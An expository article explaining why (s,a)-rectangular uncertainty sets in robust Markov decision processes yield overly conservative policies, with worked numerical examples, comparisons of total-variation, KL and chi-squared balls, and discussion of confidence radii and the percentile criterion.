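# Why (s,a)-rectangular uncertainty sets make robust policies too conservative, and what less conservative sets achieve

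## What is a robust policy, and what does (s,a)-rectangular mean?

A Markov decision process models a series of decisions in which each action brings some reward and affects the situation in which the next decision is made. Using the model requires the probability that each action leads to each outcome, and these probabilities usually come from limited data or from a simulator that is only roughly right. A robust Markov decision process uses a set of possible probabilities instead of one estimate, and looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that does best under the worst probabilities in the set.

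Much of the theory assumes that set has a particular shape, called (s,a)-rectangular, which makes the problem solvable. Critics say it also makes the resulting policies too cautious, and several groups have proposed replacements.

### A process with three states

This example, adapted from one in Grand-Clément's lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), has three states: a starting state s0, a good state G and a bad state B. In s0 the decision maker picks action a1 or a2. Either action can lead to G or B, and both of those states lead back to s0. The reward is 1 in G and 0 in the other states.

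The transition kernel gives the probability of each next state for every state-action pair. Suppose a1 leads to G with probability 0.6 and a2 with probability 0.5. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It can depend on the whole history and can randomise, but here we only need to consider "always a1" and "always a2".

The usual yardstick is the expected discounted return: the sum of all future rewards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ to the power t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The value function v(s) is the expected discounted return from state s onwards. If the chosen action reaches G with probability q, then v(G) = 1 + γv(s0) and v(B) = γv(s0), so

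v(s0) = γ[q·v(G) + (1 − q)·v(B)] = γq / (1 − γ²).

With γ = 0.9 this comes to about 4.74q. Always playing a1 is worth 2.84 and always playing a2 is worth 2.37, so always playing a1 is the better of the two policies.

### Planning against the worst kernel

That ranking depends on 0.6 being right. The environment the data come from is the source domain, and the environment where the policy will be used is the target domain. The kernel estimated in the source domain, or built into the simulator, is the nominal kernel, P0. If a1 reaches G with probability only 0.3 in the target domain, the policy that was optimal under P0 earns 1.42 there, while the rejected one still earns 2.37.

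Larger problems behave the same way, sometimes worse. *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005) starts from the observation that optimal solutions can be very sensitive to the transition probabilities. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Ou and Bi, 2024), a review, describes a further problem called the optimizer's curse. Choosing among many policies using noisy estimates tends to select one whose value is overestimated, so on average the chosen policy performs worse than expected. In a sequential problem, the same wrong estimates do harm at every step.

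Liu and Xu (2025), in *Linear Mixture Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, trained policies on 500 recorded trajectories from a simulated five-state process, then shifted the dynamics of its first step further and further from those that produced the data. The average reward of the non-robust policies fell drastically, and at large shifts every robust policy earned more than they did. The test is small and uses the kind of shift their method assumes, but it shows the failure that robust planning is meant to prevent.

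The remedy is to replace P0 by an uncertainty set U, a set of kernels that one regards as possible, and to solve a max-min problem. With R(π, P) for the expected return of policy π under kernel P, the problem is

max over π of [ min over P in U of R(π, P) ].

The inner minimum is the robust value of π. Researchers usually describe this as a game in which the decision maker commits to a policy and an adversary then picks the kernel in U that gives that policy the lowest return. The adversary is a device for getting a guarantee, not a claim that the world is hostile. A policy whose robust value is 2 earns at least 2 under every kernel in U. Grand-Clément adds that if the procedure that builds U from data produces a set containing the true kernel 95 per cent of the time, then the optimal robust value is a lower bound on the robust policy's true return at least 95 per cent of the time.

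The guarantee requires only that U contain the true kernel. Adding kernels that no real environment could have doesn't make the policy safer, but it can lower the guaranteed return and change which policy maximizes it.

### One set for each pair

Ou and Bi trace the modern form of the problem to two papers of 2005, one by Garud Iyengar and the other by Nilim and El Ghaoui. Both used the same assumption about U. For every state-action pair (s,a), fix a per-pair set U(s,a) of allowed next-state distributions. The uncertainty set is then the Cartesian product of these:

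U = the set of all kernels P such that P(·|s,a) lies in U(s,a) for every pair (s,a).

A set of this form is (s,a)-rectangular. The name fits because a rectangle in the plane is also a product of two intervals, so the choice of x does not restrict y. In the same way, the adversary chooses the worst distribution at each pair "irrespective of the transition probabilities" chosen for other pairs (*Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, 2026). A set U is (s,a)-rectangular if replacing the row for any pair in one kernel in U with the same pair's row from another kernel in U always gives a kernel in U.

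Grand-Clément's original version of the three-state process is not (s,a)-rectangular because both actions depend on the same unknown number p. Action a1 reaches G with probability p and a2 reaches it with probability 1 − p, so fixing the row for a1 also fixes the row for a2.

In practice U(s,a) is nearly always a ball around the nominal distribution P0(·|s,a), meaning all distributions p within some radius ρ of it. Three measures of distance are standard:

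- Total variation is half the sum, over next states s', of |p(s') − P0(s'|s,a)|. It equals the amount of probability one has to move to turn one distribution into the other.
- Kullback-Leibler divergence is the sum of p(s') · log[p(s') / P0(s'|s,a)].
- Chi-squared divergence is the sum of [p(s') − P0(s'|s,a)]² / P0(s'|s,a).

Kullback-Leibler and chi-squared divergence both divide by the nominal probability, so their balls exclude any distribution that puts weight on a next state that has probability zero under P0. Total variation has no such restriction, as *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states explicitly, so its ball can include distributions that put weight on those states.

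To see what the adversary does with each, suppose an action leads to three next states worth 10, 6 and 2, with nominal probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A fourth state, a crash worth 0, has nominal probability zero. The nominal expected value is 7.2.

| Distribution | Worth 10 | Worth 6 | Worth 2 | Crash, worth 0 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | 7.20 |
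| Worst in total variation, ρ = 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 6.20 |
| Worst in total variation, ρ = 0.6 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.60 |
| Worst in chi-squared, ρ = 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0 | 6.21 |
| Worst in Kullback-Leibler, ρ = 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0 | 5.76 |

(Entries are rounded.) Under total variation, the adversary ranks the next states by value, removes a total probability of ρ starting from the best state, and moves it all to the worst state. When ρ = 0.1, it moves 0.1 from the best state, which has value 10, to the crash. When ρ = 0.6, it takes all the probability from the best state and another 0.1 from the second best, so the action crashes more than half the time. Under the other two distances, the adversary only reweights the three reachable states, so the probability of a crash stays at zero.

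The radii are on different scales. In their simulations, Liu and Xu used a total-variation radius of 0.35, a Kullback-Leibler radius of 5 and a chi-squared radius of 10.

For total variation there is also a formula, which Liu and Xu use in their algorithms for a closely related set. The worst expected value is the maximum, over a cap α, of

E[min(V, α)] − ρ(α − min V),

where V is the value of the next state, E the average under the nominal distribution, and min V the lowest value of any state the ball can reach. At ρ = 0.1 the best cap is 10, which gives 7.2 − 0.1 × 10 = 6.2. So for a small radius the adversary's gain is ρ times the gap between the best next state and the worst state anywhere, however irrelevant that worst state is to the action in question.

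### The robust Bellman equation

Once the adversary can treat each pair separately, the optimal robust value function satisfies

v(s) = max over a of [ min over p in U(s,a) of Σ p(s')·( r(s,a,s') + γv(s') ) ],

where the sum runs over next states s' and r(s,a,s') is the reward for that transition. This is the ordinary Bellman equation with one change: each action now counts for its worst expected value instead of its nominal one. One solves it by starting from any guess for v and applying the right-hand side again and again, and the error shrinks at least by the factor γ on every pass. Some policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal, so there is no need to randomise or to remember the past. All this depends on the independence between pairs.

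Nilim and El Ghaoui also found that with sets built from likelihood regions or entropy bounds, the robust recursion takes almost the same amount of computation as the classical one. In their path-planning example, a robust strategy based on even a crude guess at the level of uncertainty had a much shorter worst-case travel time than the classical strategy.

In the three-state process, suppose there is little data on a1 and plenty on a2, so a1 gets a total-variation ball of radius 0.2 and every other state-action pair gets a radius of zero. The adversary shifts probability 0.2 from G to B, so a1 reaches G with probability 0.4 and is worth 1.89. Action a2 is still worth 2.37, so the robust policy plays a2.

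### The charge, and two things that "conservative" can mean

Liu and Xu call it well known that (s,a)-rectangular sets can contain "transitions that would never occur in the target domain", that large state and action spaces make this more likely, and that the resulting policies are overly conservative. They cite three papers in support.

One is *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018), by Goyal and Grand-Clement, who raise a somewhat different objection. They find rectangular sets "quite conservative" because the adversary may perturb each state without regard to the others, even when a few common factors drive the transitions everywhere. That objection applies to (s,a)-rectangular sets and also to the looser s-rectangular kind, in which the adversary chooses independently across states only. Another is an earlier paper by Liu and Xu, *Minimax Optimal and Computationally Efficient Algorithms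 for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), whose introduction makes the point about impossible transitions in one sentence, without a citation. The third, by Xiaoteng Ma and colleagues (2022), builds on Goyal and Grand-Clement's construction. By 2026 the claim had become a standard remark. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) gives it, in half a sentence, as the reason weaker notions of rectangularity exist. The claim has a plausible mechanism, but its frequent repetition is not much evidence of how conservative the sets are.

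People call a robust policy too conservative for two reasons. Its robust value, the return it guarantees, may be far below anything it will actually earn. The policy may also earn less than another policy would have in the environments that do occur.

An uncertainty set with a worse guarantee can lose less under the nominal kernel, as the three-state process shows. If both actions have a radius of 0.2, the adversary cuts a1 to 0.4 and a2 to 0.3, so the robust policy plays a1 and its robust value is 1.89. If the nominal kernel is correct, that policy earns 2.84, the most any policy could earn, because the adversary lowered both actions equally and left a1 ahead of a2. The earlier, smaller set, with a radius of 0.2 on a1 only, raises the guarantee to 2.37, but the policy switches to a2 and loses 0.47 if the nominal kernel is correct.

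Losing 0.47 in return is reasonable if a1 might really reach G only 40 per cent of the time. The policy is too conservative only if that probability could never be so low. Its user then gives up return in environments that can occur to guard against impossible ones.

The literature switches between these meanings, often without notice. When Liu and Xu (2025) prove that an (s,a)-rectangular set "can be strictly more conservative" than their own, they mean that it can be strictly larger. A larger set can never have a higher optimal robust value, so the result concerns the guarantee and leaves open whether the policy earns less in the target domain. Liu and Xu also warn against concluding that their set is always less conservative, since it relies on prior knowledge that the (s,a)-rectangular set doesn't need. Goyal and Grand-Clement separate the meanings more carefully. Their experiments report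 the worst-case reward, the reward under the nominal kernel and the empirical performance separately, and only the last two can show whether a policy gives up too much reward for robustness.

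## How does a set built pair by pair come to contain dynamics that never occur?

An (s,a)-rectangular set can contain a kernel that no real environment has, for two unrelated reasons. The set for a single state-action pair may include an impossible row, meaning a next-state distribution that never occurs, such as one that puts probability on a state the action cannot lead to. Or the product may contain an impossible combination, meaning rows that are each possible in some environment but never all occur in the same one.

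A better-shaped per-pair set can remove impossible rows, but impossible combinations of rows remain under any choice of per-pair sets that keeps every possible kernel, because the product of those sets contains every combination of their rows.

### Two crossings

A traveller can stay at home for a reward of 0.15 or take a route with two crossings. Completing both crossings gives a reward of 1, while failing at either ends the trip with a reward of 0. Rewards are not discounted. The first crossing succeeds with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, where p is a single unknown number between 0.3 and 0.7. For example, a steady wind could help at one crossing and hinder at the other.

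The route is worth p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5 and falls to 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 at either end of the range. So the route is worth at least 0.21, and the traveller should go.

A set built pair by pair allows any success probability from 0.3 to 0.7 at the first crossing and, independently, any from 0.3 to 0.7 at the second, since 1 − p covers the same range as p. The adversary picks 0.3 at each, so the route's robust value is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and the robust policy stays at home. But a success probability of 0.3 requires p = 0.3 at the first crossing and p = 0.7 at the second, so the two rows can't occur together, although each is possible separately.

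The robust policy is too conservative here because staying at home is worse than taking the route in every environment that can occur. Staying earns 0.15, while the route would earn between 0.21 and 0.25. In a plot with the first crossing's success probability on one axis and the second's on the other, the possible kernels form a line from (0.3, 0.7) to (0.7, 0.3). The rectangular set is the full square with that line as its diagonal, and the adversary chooses the corner (0.3, 0.3), which is not on the line.

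### An outcome that never follows a crossing

Suppose the model also contains a state worth −1, which other actions can lead to but a crossing never does. Let the nominal value of p be 0.5, with a total-variation ball of radius 0.2 around each crossing's distribution. If success and failure were the only possible outcomes, p could range from 0.3 to 0.7 within this ball. With the extra state, the adversary can also move probability there.

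Working backwards, the second crossing has nominal probabilities of 0.5 for success (worth 1) and 0.5 for failure (worth 0). The adversary moves 0.2 from success to the −1 state, which gives

0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.1.

At the first crossing success is now worth 0.1, because it leads to the second. The adversary makes the same move and gets

0.3 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.2 × (−1) = −0.17.

| Kernels allowed | Adversary's choice | Route's robust value | Robust policy |
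|---|---|---|---|
| One p for both crossings | p = 0.3 or p = 0.7 | 0.21 | travel |
| Success chosen separately at each crossing | success 0.3 at both | 0.09 | stay |
| Total-variation balls that admit the −1 state | success 0.3, failure 0.5, −1 state 0.2 at both | −0.17 | stay |

The impossible combination lowers the guaranteed return by 0.12, and the impossible row lowers it by a further 0.26. The second reduction depends on how bad the irrelevant state is. If that state were worth −10, the same balls would give the route a guaranteed return of −2.85, even with the crossings unchanged.

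### Which distances let the impossible state in

Kullback-Leibler and chi-squared balls exclude the −1 state because its nominal probability is zero. A chi-squared radius of 0.16, or a Kullback-Leibler radius of about 0.082, allows exactly the success probabilities from 0.3 to 0.7. The route's robust value is again 0.09, and the traveller still stays at home, because these balls still allow the impossible combination.

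Whether a total variation set can include next states with zero nominal probability depends on how a paper defines the distance. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) defines total variation, chi-squared and Kullback-Leibler as the nominal average of f(t), where t is the ratio of the new probability to the nominal one and f(t) is |t − 1|/2, (t − 1)² and t·log t respectively. The ratio is undefined where the nominal probability is zero, so the formula leaves those next states out. *Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines total variation as half the sum of absolute differences between the new and nominal probabilities, so its sets can include those states.

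The distinction is easy to miss. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) point out in a footnote to *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* that the earlier work on sample-efficient learning with total-variation sets used the ratio definition, and so implicitly ruled out new states. Although both definitions have the same name and radius in the crossings example, they give 0.09 and −0.17.

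Other common sets also differ in whether they allow unreachable states. The contamination model does, because it replaces a fraction δ of the nominal distribution with any distribution the adversary chooses. Its worst expected value is therefore (1 − δ) times the nominal average plus δ times the lowest value of any state. With δ = 0.2, the route's worst expected value is −0.12. A set that only limits how far each probability may rise relative to its nominal value excludes unreachable states. A limit of 1.4 times the nominal value again gives the interval from 0.3 to 0.7.

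A distance that excludes new states is not always the right choice. A next state can have nominal probability zero because it is impossible, because the simulator's designer forgot it, or because it hasn't appeared in the data yet. A next state with a true probability of 2 per cent fails to appear in 50 independent trials about 36 per cent of the time. A Kullback-Leibler ball around the observed frequencies would then exclude it at any radius, so the robust policy would have no protection against it.

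Lu and colleagues call this possibility support shift, meaning that the target domain can reach states that the source domain cannot reach or hardly ever reaches. They prove that it can prevent learning altogether. For any learner that gathers data only by acting in the source domain, there is some problem in which its total shortfall grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

They avoid this by assuming that the lowest robust value of any state is zero. Moving probability to such a state then has the same effect as deleting that probability, and the problem becomes equivalent to one with a heavier discount and a bounded-ratio set, which never leaves the reachable states. The −1 state violates that assumption, which is why it is so harmful here.

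### Impossible rows among reachable states

Ruling out unreachable states doesn't remove every impossible next-state distribution. Liu and Xu give an example with three next states and a nominal distribution that mixes two known distributions, called modes, in equal parts. In the target domain, the mixing weight can shift by up to 1/8, but the modes stay the same. The possible distributions form a short line segment, and the smallest total-variation ball that covers it has radius 0.1. The ball is two-dimensional, so nearly all the distributions in it are off the segment and can't occur.

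A delivery example shows how much the adversary gains from the extra room. A van can arrive on time (worth 10), arrive late (worth 8) or break down (worth 0). The probabilities of these outcomes are 0.9, 0 and 0.1 on dry roads, and 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 on icy roads. If dry and icy roads are equally likely, the nominal distribution is 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, with an average value of 8.2.

A shift of 1/8 towards ice moves 0.1 of probability from on time to late and lowers the average to 8.0. The weather has no effect on breakdowns. The total-variation ball of radius 0.1 also allows the adversary to move that 0.1 from on time to breakdown, which lowers the average to 7.2. A chi-squared ball just large enough to cover the segment, with radius 0.045, is less conservative but still allows a breakdown probability of 0.16, which gives an average of 7.59. All three outcomes have positive nominal probability,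 so a rule about unreachable states would not exclude these extra distributions. A user can call them impossible only if they know that ice doesn't cause breakdowns.

### The smallest rectangular set around the possible kernels

The set of transition kernels that can occur has an (s,a)-rectangular extension, which is the smallest (s,a)-rectangular set that contains it. The extension consists of every kernel formed by choosing, for each state-action pair, a row that some kernel in the original set has there. These rows can come from different kernels, so the extension can include combinations that never occur.

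The s-rectangular extension keeps more of the coupling. For each state, it collects the combinations of action rows that occur in some kernel in the original set, then takes the product over states only. It therefore preserves constraints between actions in the same state but not between states.

Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, set out how the three sets relate. The original set lies inside its s-rectangular extension, which lies inside its (s,a)-rectangular extension. A larger set can't have a higher robust value, so for every policy,

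value over the (s,a)-rectangular extension ≤ value over the s-rectangular extension ≤ value over the original set.

The same order holds for the best guaranteed value, since it holds for each policy separately.

Either inequality can be strict. In the crossings example, the two extensions coincide because each crossing offers only one action, so the whole drop from 0.21 to 0.09 comes from separating the states. In Grand-Clément's original form of the three-state process from the previous section, the shared p links two actions of the same state, so the s-rectangular extension adds nothing and the whole drop comes from separating the actions.

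Let p again lie between 0.3 and 0.7. The two actions' probabilities of reaching G add up to 1, so a policy that picks each action with probability 0.5 reaches G with probability 0.5 whatever p is, and its robust value is 2.37. The (s,a)-rectangular extension also contains a model in which both actions reach G with probability 0.3, so no policy can guarantee more than 1.42 over that set.

Even when the coupled set is written down correctly, the robust Bellman recursion can bring in dynamics that never occur. It minimises at one pair (or one state) at a time, so it uses only the collection of rows available there. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that, whatever set one begins with, the recursion returns the robust value over the corresponding rectangular extension. In the crossings example, the recursion first minimises 1 − p at the second crossing and gets 0.3, at p = 0.7. It then minimises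 0.3p at the first crossing and gets 0.09, at p = 0.3, although p has the same value at both crossings.

Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the success probability can change between crossings. Grand-Clément shows in the lecture notes that if the adversary may choose a new kernel in every period, after seeing the current state and action, the worst-case return over a coupled set equals the worst-case return over its (s,a)-rectangular extension. If the wind can turn between the crossings, the success probability can be 0.3 at both, so 0.09 is the right figure and the traveller should stay at home.

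So treating the pairs as independent exactly models a shared parameter that can jump between the ends of its range from one step to the next. It is too pessimistic if the parameter stays fixed, and somewhat too pessimistic if it drifts slowly.

### When independence costs nothing

If the probability of success is instead p at both crossings, as with a wind that helps or hinders equally at each, the route is worth p². Its lowest value is 0.09, at p = 0.3. An adversary that chooses independently at each crossing again picks 0.3 both times and also gets 0.09, so the gap disappears. The rectangular set contains as many impossible kernels as before, since the possible ones still form a diagonal line in the same square, but the worst-case corner, (0.3, 0.3), is now on that line.

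The effect of the extension depends on whether one kernel in the original set can contain the worst rows for all pairs. Grand-Clément and colleagues call the general condition simultaneous solvability, which requires a single kernel in the original set to solve the adversary's minimisation at every state at once, or at every pair in the (s,a)-rectangular case. If such a kernel exists for the values the recursion converges to, the policy's return under that kernel equals the recursion's answer, so extending the set does not lower the policy's worst-case return.

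Goyal and Grand-Clement give a small example of such a set, in which two states have one action each and share an unknown next-state distribution w. The set's rectangular extension lets the two states have different distributions. But if the reward doesn't depend on the next state, the w with the lowest average continuation value is the worst case at both states. A theorem on sets built from shared factors generalises this.

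Grand-Clément's notes give an example with the opposite property, "conflicting" worst-case kernels. A decision maker starts in one of two states with equal probability, and only the first reward counts. In the first state, the better action earns 1 − p on average. In the second, a safe action earns 0 and a gamble earns 2p − 1. Both states share the same p, which can be anywhere from 0 to 1.

A rectangular set lets the adversary choose p separately in each state, so it sets p = 1 in the first and p = 0 in the second. The gamble then looks very bad, so the robust policy plays safe, and its guaranteed value is 0. If both states must share the same p, the gamble's return is high exactly when the first state's return is low. Taking the gamble half the time then offsets the first state and yields an overall return of 0.25 for every p, which is the best possible guarantee.

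Unlike staying at home, the rectangular policy here is not worse in every environment that can occur. It gives up the guarantee, but its return of (1 − p)/2 is higher than 0.25 when p is below one half and lower when p is above it.

### When impossible kernels change the decision

Whether the traveller goes depends on the reward for staying home. The robust policy travels when that reward is below 0.21 with a shared p, below 0.09 with independent crossings, and below −0.17 with the total-variation balls that admit the −1 state. If the reward were 0.05, the traveller would still go under the independent set, and the only harm would be a guarantee of 0.09 instead of 0.21. If it were 0.30, the traveller would stay home under every set, which is correct because the route is never worth more than 0.25.

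Between the thresholds, including the impossible state in the balls makes the robust policy worse. For example, if staying at home carried a penalty of 0.1, the policy would still keep the traveller there, and the loss would be between 0.31 and 0.35 in every environment that can occur.

Impossible kernels therefore harm the policy only if the adversary gains by using them and the gain is large enough to push a good policy's value below that of a worse one. The adversary gains nothing from many of them. Lu and colleagues apply their method to inventory control, where customer demand is uncertain. They convert this uncertainty into a total-variation ball around the distribution of the next stock level, and they call the ball conservative.

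Such a ball allows jumps to a stock level higher than the stock held plus the amount ordered, which no demand could cause. The adversary gains nothing from those jumps, because the worst state in the model is an emergency state of value zero, and the adversary shifts probability only to that state. Heavy demand might really cause an emergency when stock is low, but a single day's demand may be unable to cause one when the warehouse is full. In that case, the adversary does benefit from an impossible row.

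After solving a problem with a rectangular set, one can check whether the impossible kernels in the set lowered the best guarantee. They did not if the policy that is optimal for the set is also optimal under some possible kernel and earns exactly its guaranteed value there. No other policy earns more under that kernel, so none can have a higher guarantee over the possible kernels.

The original crossings example fails the check, as it should. To pass, staying at home would have to be the best policy for some possible p, but the route is worth at least 0.21 for all of them. Checking only whether the chosen policy's own worst case is possible would miss the problem, because staying at home earns 0.15 under every kernel, possible or not. The impossible kernel distorted the value of the route, which the traveller rejected.

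## Why would more states and actions make the pessimism worse, and can a better-chosen radius cure it?

Liu and Xu argue that impossible transitions are more likely when there are many states and actions. Even if they are right, the adversary's gain need not grow. Under total variation, the adversary gains at each step at most ρ times the gap between the value function's highest and lowest values, and this bound does not include the number of states.

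The spread also has a limit. *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2023) proves that if every reward lies between 0 and 1, the robust value function of any policy has a spread of at most 1/(γ·max{1 − γ, ρ}). The adversary can send probability ρ to the worst state on every step, from any state, so the advantage of a good start lasts only about 1/ρ steps. With γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.1, the spread is at most 10.1, compared with up to 100 for an ordinary value function. Adding a state worse than all the others may widen the spread, but not past this limit.

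So if pessimism does grow with the size of the problem, the growth must come from the radius people choose, the way errors at many state-action pairs combine, or pairs that the data barely cover.

### A radius that grows with the number of states

A radius can guard against two kinds of error. The target domain may differ from the source domain, which more source data cannot change, or the nominal kernel may be wrong because it was estimated from a limited sample. To guard against sampling error, users usually want a ball that contains the true distribution at every state-action pair with, say, 95 per cent confidence, and the radius of that ball depends on the number of states.

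*Beyond Confidence Regions* (Russel and Petrik, 2019) uses the L1 distance, which is twice the total-variation distance and so never exceeds 2. Suppose there are S states, A actions, and n observed transitions from each state-action pair. The derivation has four steps.

1. The L1 distance between the observed frequencies and the true distribution is twice the largest gap between the probabilities that the two assign to the same subset of next states.
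2. For one fixed subset, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from its mean) puts the chance of a gap above ψ/2 at no more than exp(−nψ²/2).
3. There are 2^S − 2 subsets to consider, leaving out the empty one and the full one. Adding up their failure chances, a step called the union bound, gives (2^S − 2)·exp(−nψ²/2).
4. For all SA pairs to hold at once with confidence 1 − δ, each pair may fail with probability at most δ/(SA).

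Solving for ψ, and dropping the −2, gives the radius

ψ = sqrt( (2/n) · log(2^S · SA/δ) ).

The logarithm of 2^S is proportional to S, so the radius grows roughly as the square root of the number of states. The table uses n = 1000, A = 10 and δ = 0.05. Its last two columns show the radius under weaker requirements.

| States | Ball valid for every value function | Ranking of the states by value known beforehand | One value function, fixed beforehand |
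|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| 1000 | 1.19 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

With 1000 states and 1000 observations of each state-action pair, the ball lets the adversary move 59 per cent of the probability to any states. With the same number of observations per pair and about 2,900 states, the radius reaches 2 and the ball contains every distribution. Getting back to a radius of 0.17 with 1000 states would take about 48,500 observations per pair. The number of actions hardly matters here. With 100 states, going from 10 actions to 1000 raises the radius from 0.40 to 0.41.

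The middle column uses a formula that Russel and Petrik derive for problems where the order of the states by value is known, as in some inventory problems where more stock is never worse. The adversary then has only about S relevant subsets, so 2^S · SA becomes S²A. The last column applies Hoeffding's inequality directly to the average of a single value function, which involves no subsets. Nearly all the growth in the first column therefore comes from covering every possible value function at once.

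Knowing which next states are possible helps just as much. If each action in a 1000-state problem can lead to only ten known states, 2^10 replaces 2^1000 and the radius falls from 1.19 to 0.20. In their experiments, Russel and Petrik give the Hoeffding sets a similar advantage by treating every transition absent from the data as impossible, which again risks excluding a rare outcome that hasn't occurred yet.

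### Errors that would partly cancel

Suppose a policy's return depends equally on 100 state-action pairs, and sampling error at each pair shifts the return by an independent amount with standard deviation 0.1. Independent errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the total is 0.1 × sqrt(100) = 1. The return falls short of its estimate by more than 1.64 only about 5 per cent of the time.

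A product set cannot represent this. To contain all 100 true rows with 95 per cent confidence, it must allow each pair an error of about 3.29 standard deviations, and the adversary then picks the worst allowed error for every pair. The guaranteed return drops by 100 × 0.329 = 32.9, which is 20 times the shortfall worth worrying about. The union bound over pairs accounts for a factor of 2, and adding the worst cases accounts for a factor of 10. In general, m independent errors of size σ add up to about sqrt(m)·σ, while the product set allows for a total of m·σ.

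The discount factor caps the damage the adversary can do, however many state-action pairs there are. But independent errors would do less damage as a policy spreads its visits over more pairs, so the gap between the two kinds of damage widens. This is probably the best argument that more states and actions worsen the pessimism even at a fixed radius.

The argument fails when errors don't cancel. If the policy visits the same pair 100 times, that error recurs 100 times, and m·σ is the right penalty. It is also the right penalty for a simulator with the wrong friction coefficient, which may push every pair in the same bad direction.

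Kumar, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes*, find that the worst kernel the adversary can choose is a rank-one perturbation of the nominal one. The adversary changes the next-state probabilities in the same pattern for every state-action pair, and only the size of the change varies between pairs. Errors from separate samples would not share a pattern like this.

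The gap can compound quickly, as the crossings example from the previous section shows when the route has ten crossings. Five succeed with probability p and five with probability 1 − p, where p is between 0.3 and 0.7. The prize is now 10,000, because completing all ten crossings is rare.

| Assumption about the ten success probabilities | Value of the route |
|---|---|
| All equal 0.5 | 9.77 |
| One shared p, at its worst | 4.08 |
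| Ten independent draws, uniform between 0.3 and 0.7: value exceeded 95 per cent of the time | about 2.1 |
| Ten separate choices by the adversary | 0.059 |

With a shared p, the worst case is 0.21^5 times the prize. An adversary that chooses each probability separately can reduce this to 0.3^10 times the prize, which is smaller by a factor of (7/3)^5, or about 69. With two crossings the factor was only 7/3. If staying at home is worth 1, the rectangular policy stays at home, although the route is worth between 4.08 and 9.77 for every possible p. Even if the ten probabilities are drawn independently, the route's value falls below 1 in under 1 per cent of cases.

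The pessimism compounds with the number of steps taken before a final outcome. A problem with a million states would show none of this effect if every decision led straight to a final outcome, and heavy discounting weakens the compounding.

### Pairs with little or no data

The confidence radius was based on 1000 observations of every state-action pair. A real dataset has a fixed size, so adding states or actions leaves fewer records for each pair. With 100,000 records spread evenly over 10 states and 10 actions, each pair has 1000 records and the radius is 0.17. With 100 states and still 10 actions, each pair has 100 records and the radius is 1.26. With 1000 states, each pair has 10 records and the formula gives 11.9, far above the maximum of 2. Adding actions also increases the radius. With 10 states and 100 actions, each pair has 100 records and the radius is 0.58.

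For a 95 per cent region with 10 actions, a state-action pair needs at least 8 observations before its ball excludes any transition distribution when there are 10 states, 40 when there are 100, and 353 when there are 1000. With fewer observations, the adversary may make the action lead to the worst state in the model with certainty.

Treating an untried action as terrible is often sensible, since nobody knows what it does. This does little harm if the same state offers a well-observed alternative. But if every action in a state lacks data, the state itself looks terrible, and so do the actions that lead to it, including those with plenty of data.

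Uneven data make this worse. Shi and colleagues study data collected beforehand and assume that every state-action pair makes up at least some minimum share of the records. In their bounds on the amount of data needed, the reciprocal of that share replaces the number of pairs, so the rarest pair determines how much data the whole problem needs.

Uncertainty sets can remain (s,a)-rectangular even when the statistics used to build them pool data across pairs. Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, point out that a hierarchical Bayesian model, which assumes that states are somewhat similar, can generalise among states even with far fewer records than states. Pooling of this kind makes the per-pair sets smaller than if each were built only from its own pair's records.

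### What a guarantee requires

All these radii are chosen so that the uncertainty set contains the true kernel. This condition is sufficient for a guarantee but not necessary.

What a cautious user usually wants is a return that the policy will achieve with high confidence. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, developed this aim into what researchers call the percentile criterion: choose the policy π and the number y so that y is as large as possible while

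Probability[ R(π, P) ≥ y ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The probability is over the kernels P that remain plausible given the data, not over the random outcomes of a single trial, because R(π, P) is already an expected return. Setting δ = 0 recovers the worst case over all plausible kernels, and δ = 0.5 maximises the median. In the ten-crossings example with independent draws, the route is worth about 2.1 under the criterion at δ = 0.05, so the traveller goes.

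Solving this problem exactly is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) still addresses it directly, giving mixed-integer programs and heuristics for a finite list of possible parameter values and applying them to stocking supplies for a slow-onset disaster. Russel and Petrik instead use robust planning as an approximation. They treat the robust value as a lower bound on y and try to make that bound as high as possible.

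Their main observation is that the bound holds under a much weaker condition than containing the true kernel. Let v̂ be the robust value function of the chosen policy. The guarantee is valid if, at every state, for the action the policy takes there,

min over p in U(s,a) of Σ p(s')·v̂(s') ≤ Σ p*(s')·v̂(s'),

where p* is the true distribution. The set only has to contain something at least as bad as the truth, as measured by one value function. Suppose the true average value of the next state is 2.5. A "set" consisting of a single distribution with an average of 2.0 gives a valid guarantee, although it excludes the truth altogether.

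They propose two kinds of Bayesian set. Both start from a prior over kernels and sample from the posterior, the updated distribution given the data. The simpler kind is still a confidence region, a ball centred on the average sample with the smallest radius that covers a share 1 − δ/(SA) of the samples.

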